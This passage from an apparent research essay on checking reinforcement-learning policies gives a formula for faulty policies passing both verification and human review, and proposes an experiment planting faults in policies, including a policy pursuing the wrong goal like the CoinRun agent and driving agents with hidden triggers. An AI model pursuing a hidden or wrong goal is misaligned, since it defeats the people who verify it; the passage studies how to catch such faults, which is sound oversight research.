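In the middle row, the review finds half of the policies that verification catches and half of those that verification misses, so the two methods are independent. In the last row, the review is no better overall, but it finds exactly the policies that verification misses.

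The general formula is fmr / (1 − f + fmr). Here f is the share of policies that are faulty, m is the share of faulty policies that verification misses, and r is the share of those that the review also misses. In the middle row, f = 0.1, m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, which gives 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1 per cent. Researchers can measure f and m without a review, but to measure r they have to apply both methods to the same faulty policies.

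The formula assumes that sound policies always pass. If the reviewers wrongly reject 10 per cent of them, they lose 90 sound policies while catching 10 faulty ones, and 1.2 per cent of the policies that pass are still faulty. Reviewers who tossed a coin would also catch half of the remaining faulty policies, but they would reject half of the sound ones, so the chance that a passing policy is faulty would stay at 2.2 per cent. Review therefore reduces that chance only if it rejects a larger share of faulty policies than of sound ones.

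More testing might do just as well. If each of the 20 remaining faulty policies fails in one run out of 100, 69 extra runs per policy would expose about half of them. But simulated runs would not help if the simulator leaves out whatever causes the failure.

### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers could measure how much explanations add to verification by planting known faults in policies and seeing which methods find them. Parts of this experiment have already been done. The annual contests for neural-network verifiers include problems with hidden counterexamples, but they test the verifiers, not the people who use them. Amitai and colleagues gave students driving agents with hidden triggers, but they compared only ways of watching the agents and did not give any of the students a proof.

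The experiment on human judgement outlined earlier would show whether people with both tools approve fewer faulty policies. A planted-fault experiment would also record exactly which faults each method finds, and compare the methods with additional testing at the same cost. It could work as follows:

1. One team trains a large set of policies and plants a single fault in about half of them.
2. Reviewers who do not know which policies are faulty work in four groups. They use verification alone, explanations alone, both, or verification with extra testing.
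3. Every group gets the same budget of working hours and computing time. The group with verification alone can therefore spend the time it saves on checking more properties.
4. Reviewers decide whether to reject each policy and describe any fault they find. A fault counts as found only if the description identifies it, since a guess could also lead to a rejection.
5. The researchers count the faults that each group finds and the sound policies that it rejects.

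The choice of faults would determine what the experiment can show. Some faults should violate the written specification, such as a vehicle braking too late in a rare situation. Others should fall outside the specification but inside the model, such as several short visits to unsafe zones that add up to more than 20 steps. A third group could make the policy pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent does. The last group should involve something the model omits, such as a sensor that stops working in rain.

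If explanations add something to verification, they should help most with the second and third groups. Explanations that mostly reveal violations of the specification would only repeat the verifier's work. Neither tool should do well on the last group unless reviewers also have data from outside the model. Giving such data to some of the reviewers would test this.

Some of the sound policies should look suspicious, such as a sepsis policy that achieves the best possible survival probability in the model but ranks the previous dose first. Reviewers who reject it for that ranking alone would be raising a false alarm, at least within the model.

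The experiment would also have to be large, because only the faults that verification misses show what the explanations add. If verification misses 20 of 100 planted faults and reviewers with explanations find ten of those 20, their true detection rate for such faults could plausibly lie anywhere between about 28 and 72 per cent. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 96 faults that verification misses. Planting mostly faults of this kind would take less work than planting 480 and hoping that a fifth get past the verifier.

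Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in training, because someone has to think of them first. Researchers could therefore also use some natural faults, such as those in König and colleagues' cart-pole trees that passed a ten-step check but failed in longer runs.
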